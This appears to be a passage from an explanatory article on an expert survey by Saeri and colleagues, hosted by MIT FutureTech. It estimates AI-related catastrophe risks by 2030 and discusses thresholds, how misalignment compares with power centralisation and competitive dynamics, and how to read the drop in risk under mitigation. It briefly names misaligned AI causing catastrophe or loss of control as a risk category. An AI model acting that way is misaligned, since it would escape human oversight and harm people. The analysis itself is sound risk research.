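The study's threshold for a catastrophe is low by the standards of existential risk. More than a million deaths would qualify, which is about one person in 8,000. Financial losses of $100 billion would also qualify, which is less than a thousandth of annual world output. The flash crash of 2010 briefly wiped out ten times that amount. MIT FutureTech, the research group that hosts the results, explains that experts had to use the highest level that any kind of harm reached, so financial losses alone could count as a catastrophe.

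Saeri and colleagues compare their results with those of forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of about 800 million deaths and produced estimates of between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent by 2030. The threshold may not explain the whole difference, because forecasters also tend to give lower numbers than subject specialists. But the comparison shows that a 17 per cent chance of "catastrophe" is a poor guide to the probability of extinction.

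The same level of the scale includes permanent authoritarian rule over the world, which many people would count as an existential catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues admit that this may be much worse than a million deaths. If two experts both gave power centralisation 18 points, one might therefore have had a costly monopoly in mind and the other a global dictatorship.

This affects how alignment compares with societal problems. If one misalignment catastrophe in ten led to extinction or something comparable, but only one power-centralisation catastrophe in 100 did, the existential risks over five years would be about 1.7 and 0.18 per cent, even though the two dangers are almost level in the table. If most experts had permanent dictatorship in mind when they rated power centralisation, the order could be reversed. The study didn't record which outcomes the experts had in mind, so it doesn't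 show which of the two deserves more attention from people who mainly want to prevent extinction.

The five-year limit biases the ranking against slow dangers. If people gradually lost their influence over 30 years, perhaps none of the worst effects would arrive by 2030. Saeri and colleagues also suspect that experts find it easier to imagine a cyberattack crossing a threshold than a gradual social change doing so. The experts gave their last answers eight months before the break-in at Hugging Face, which might have changed some minds about groups of agents.

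### What the fall in the numbers means

The difference between the two columns is probably not a reliable measure of how much good each kind of work would do. Competitive dynamics fell by 58 per cent, misalignment by about 47 per cent and power centralisation by 39 per cent. If these falls did measure the benefit of the work, competitive dynamics would seem the easiest of the three to deal with, which would surprise most people who have worked on them.

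Saeri and colleagues warn against this reading. Experts may have thought some risks were easier to reduce, but they may also have thought that measures against those risks were already under way. Risks that started higher also had further to fall, though that can't explain why competitive dynamics fell the most, since it started lowest of the five. The survey described the measures in a single sentence, so experts may have imagined different ones.

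Another possible explanation is that, in the survey's second scenario, experts were told to assume that companies and governments make sensible efforts to reduce the risk. That assumption removes much of the problem of racing. It is like asking how dangerous overfishing would be if all the fishing companies agreed to fish responsibly. The hard technical work on misalignment would remain even under this assumption.

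Power centralisation fell less, which fits one expert's comment that the companies developing AI are often the best placed to profit from it and can use their gains to keep their position. MIT's summary of the study adds that guardrails on AI models may not be enough for problems like this, and suggests competition policy and protections for workers. These are mostly jobs for governments, though researchers can measure how concentrated power has become. The survey includes no estimate of how much that research would help.

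Saeri and colleagues propose a further study in which experts would rate specific measures for effectiveness and tractability. To compare research areas, the experts would have to assess extinction and permanent loss of control separately from financial losses, and over a period longer than five years. They would also have to estimate what a given amount of extra research on each problem could achieve if rival companies kept behaving as they do now.
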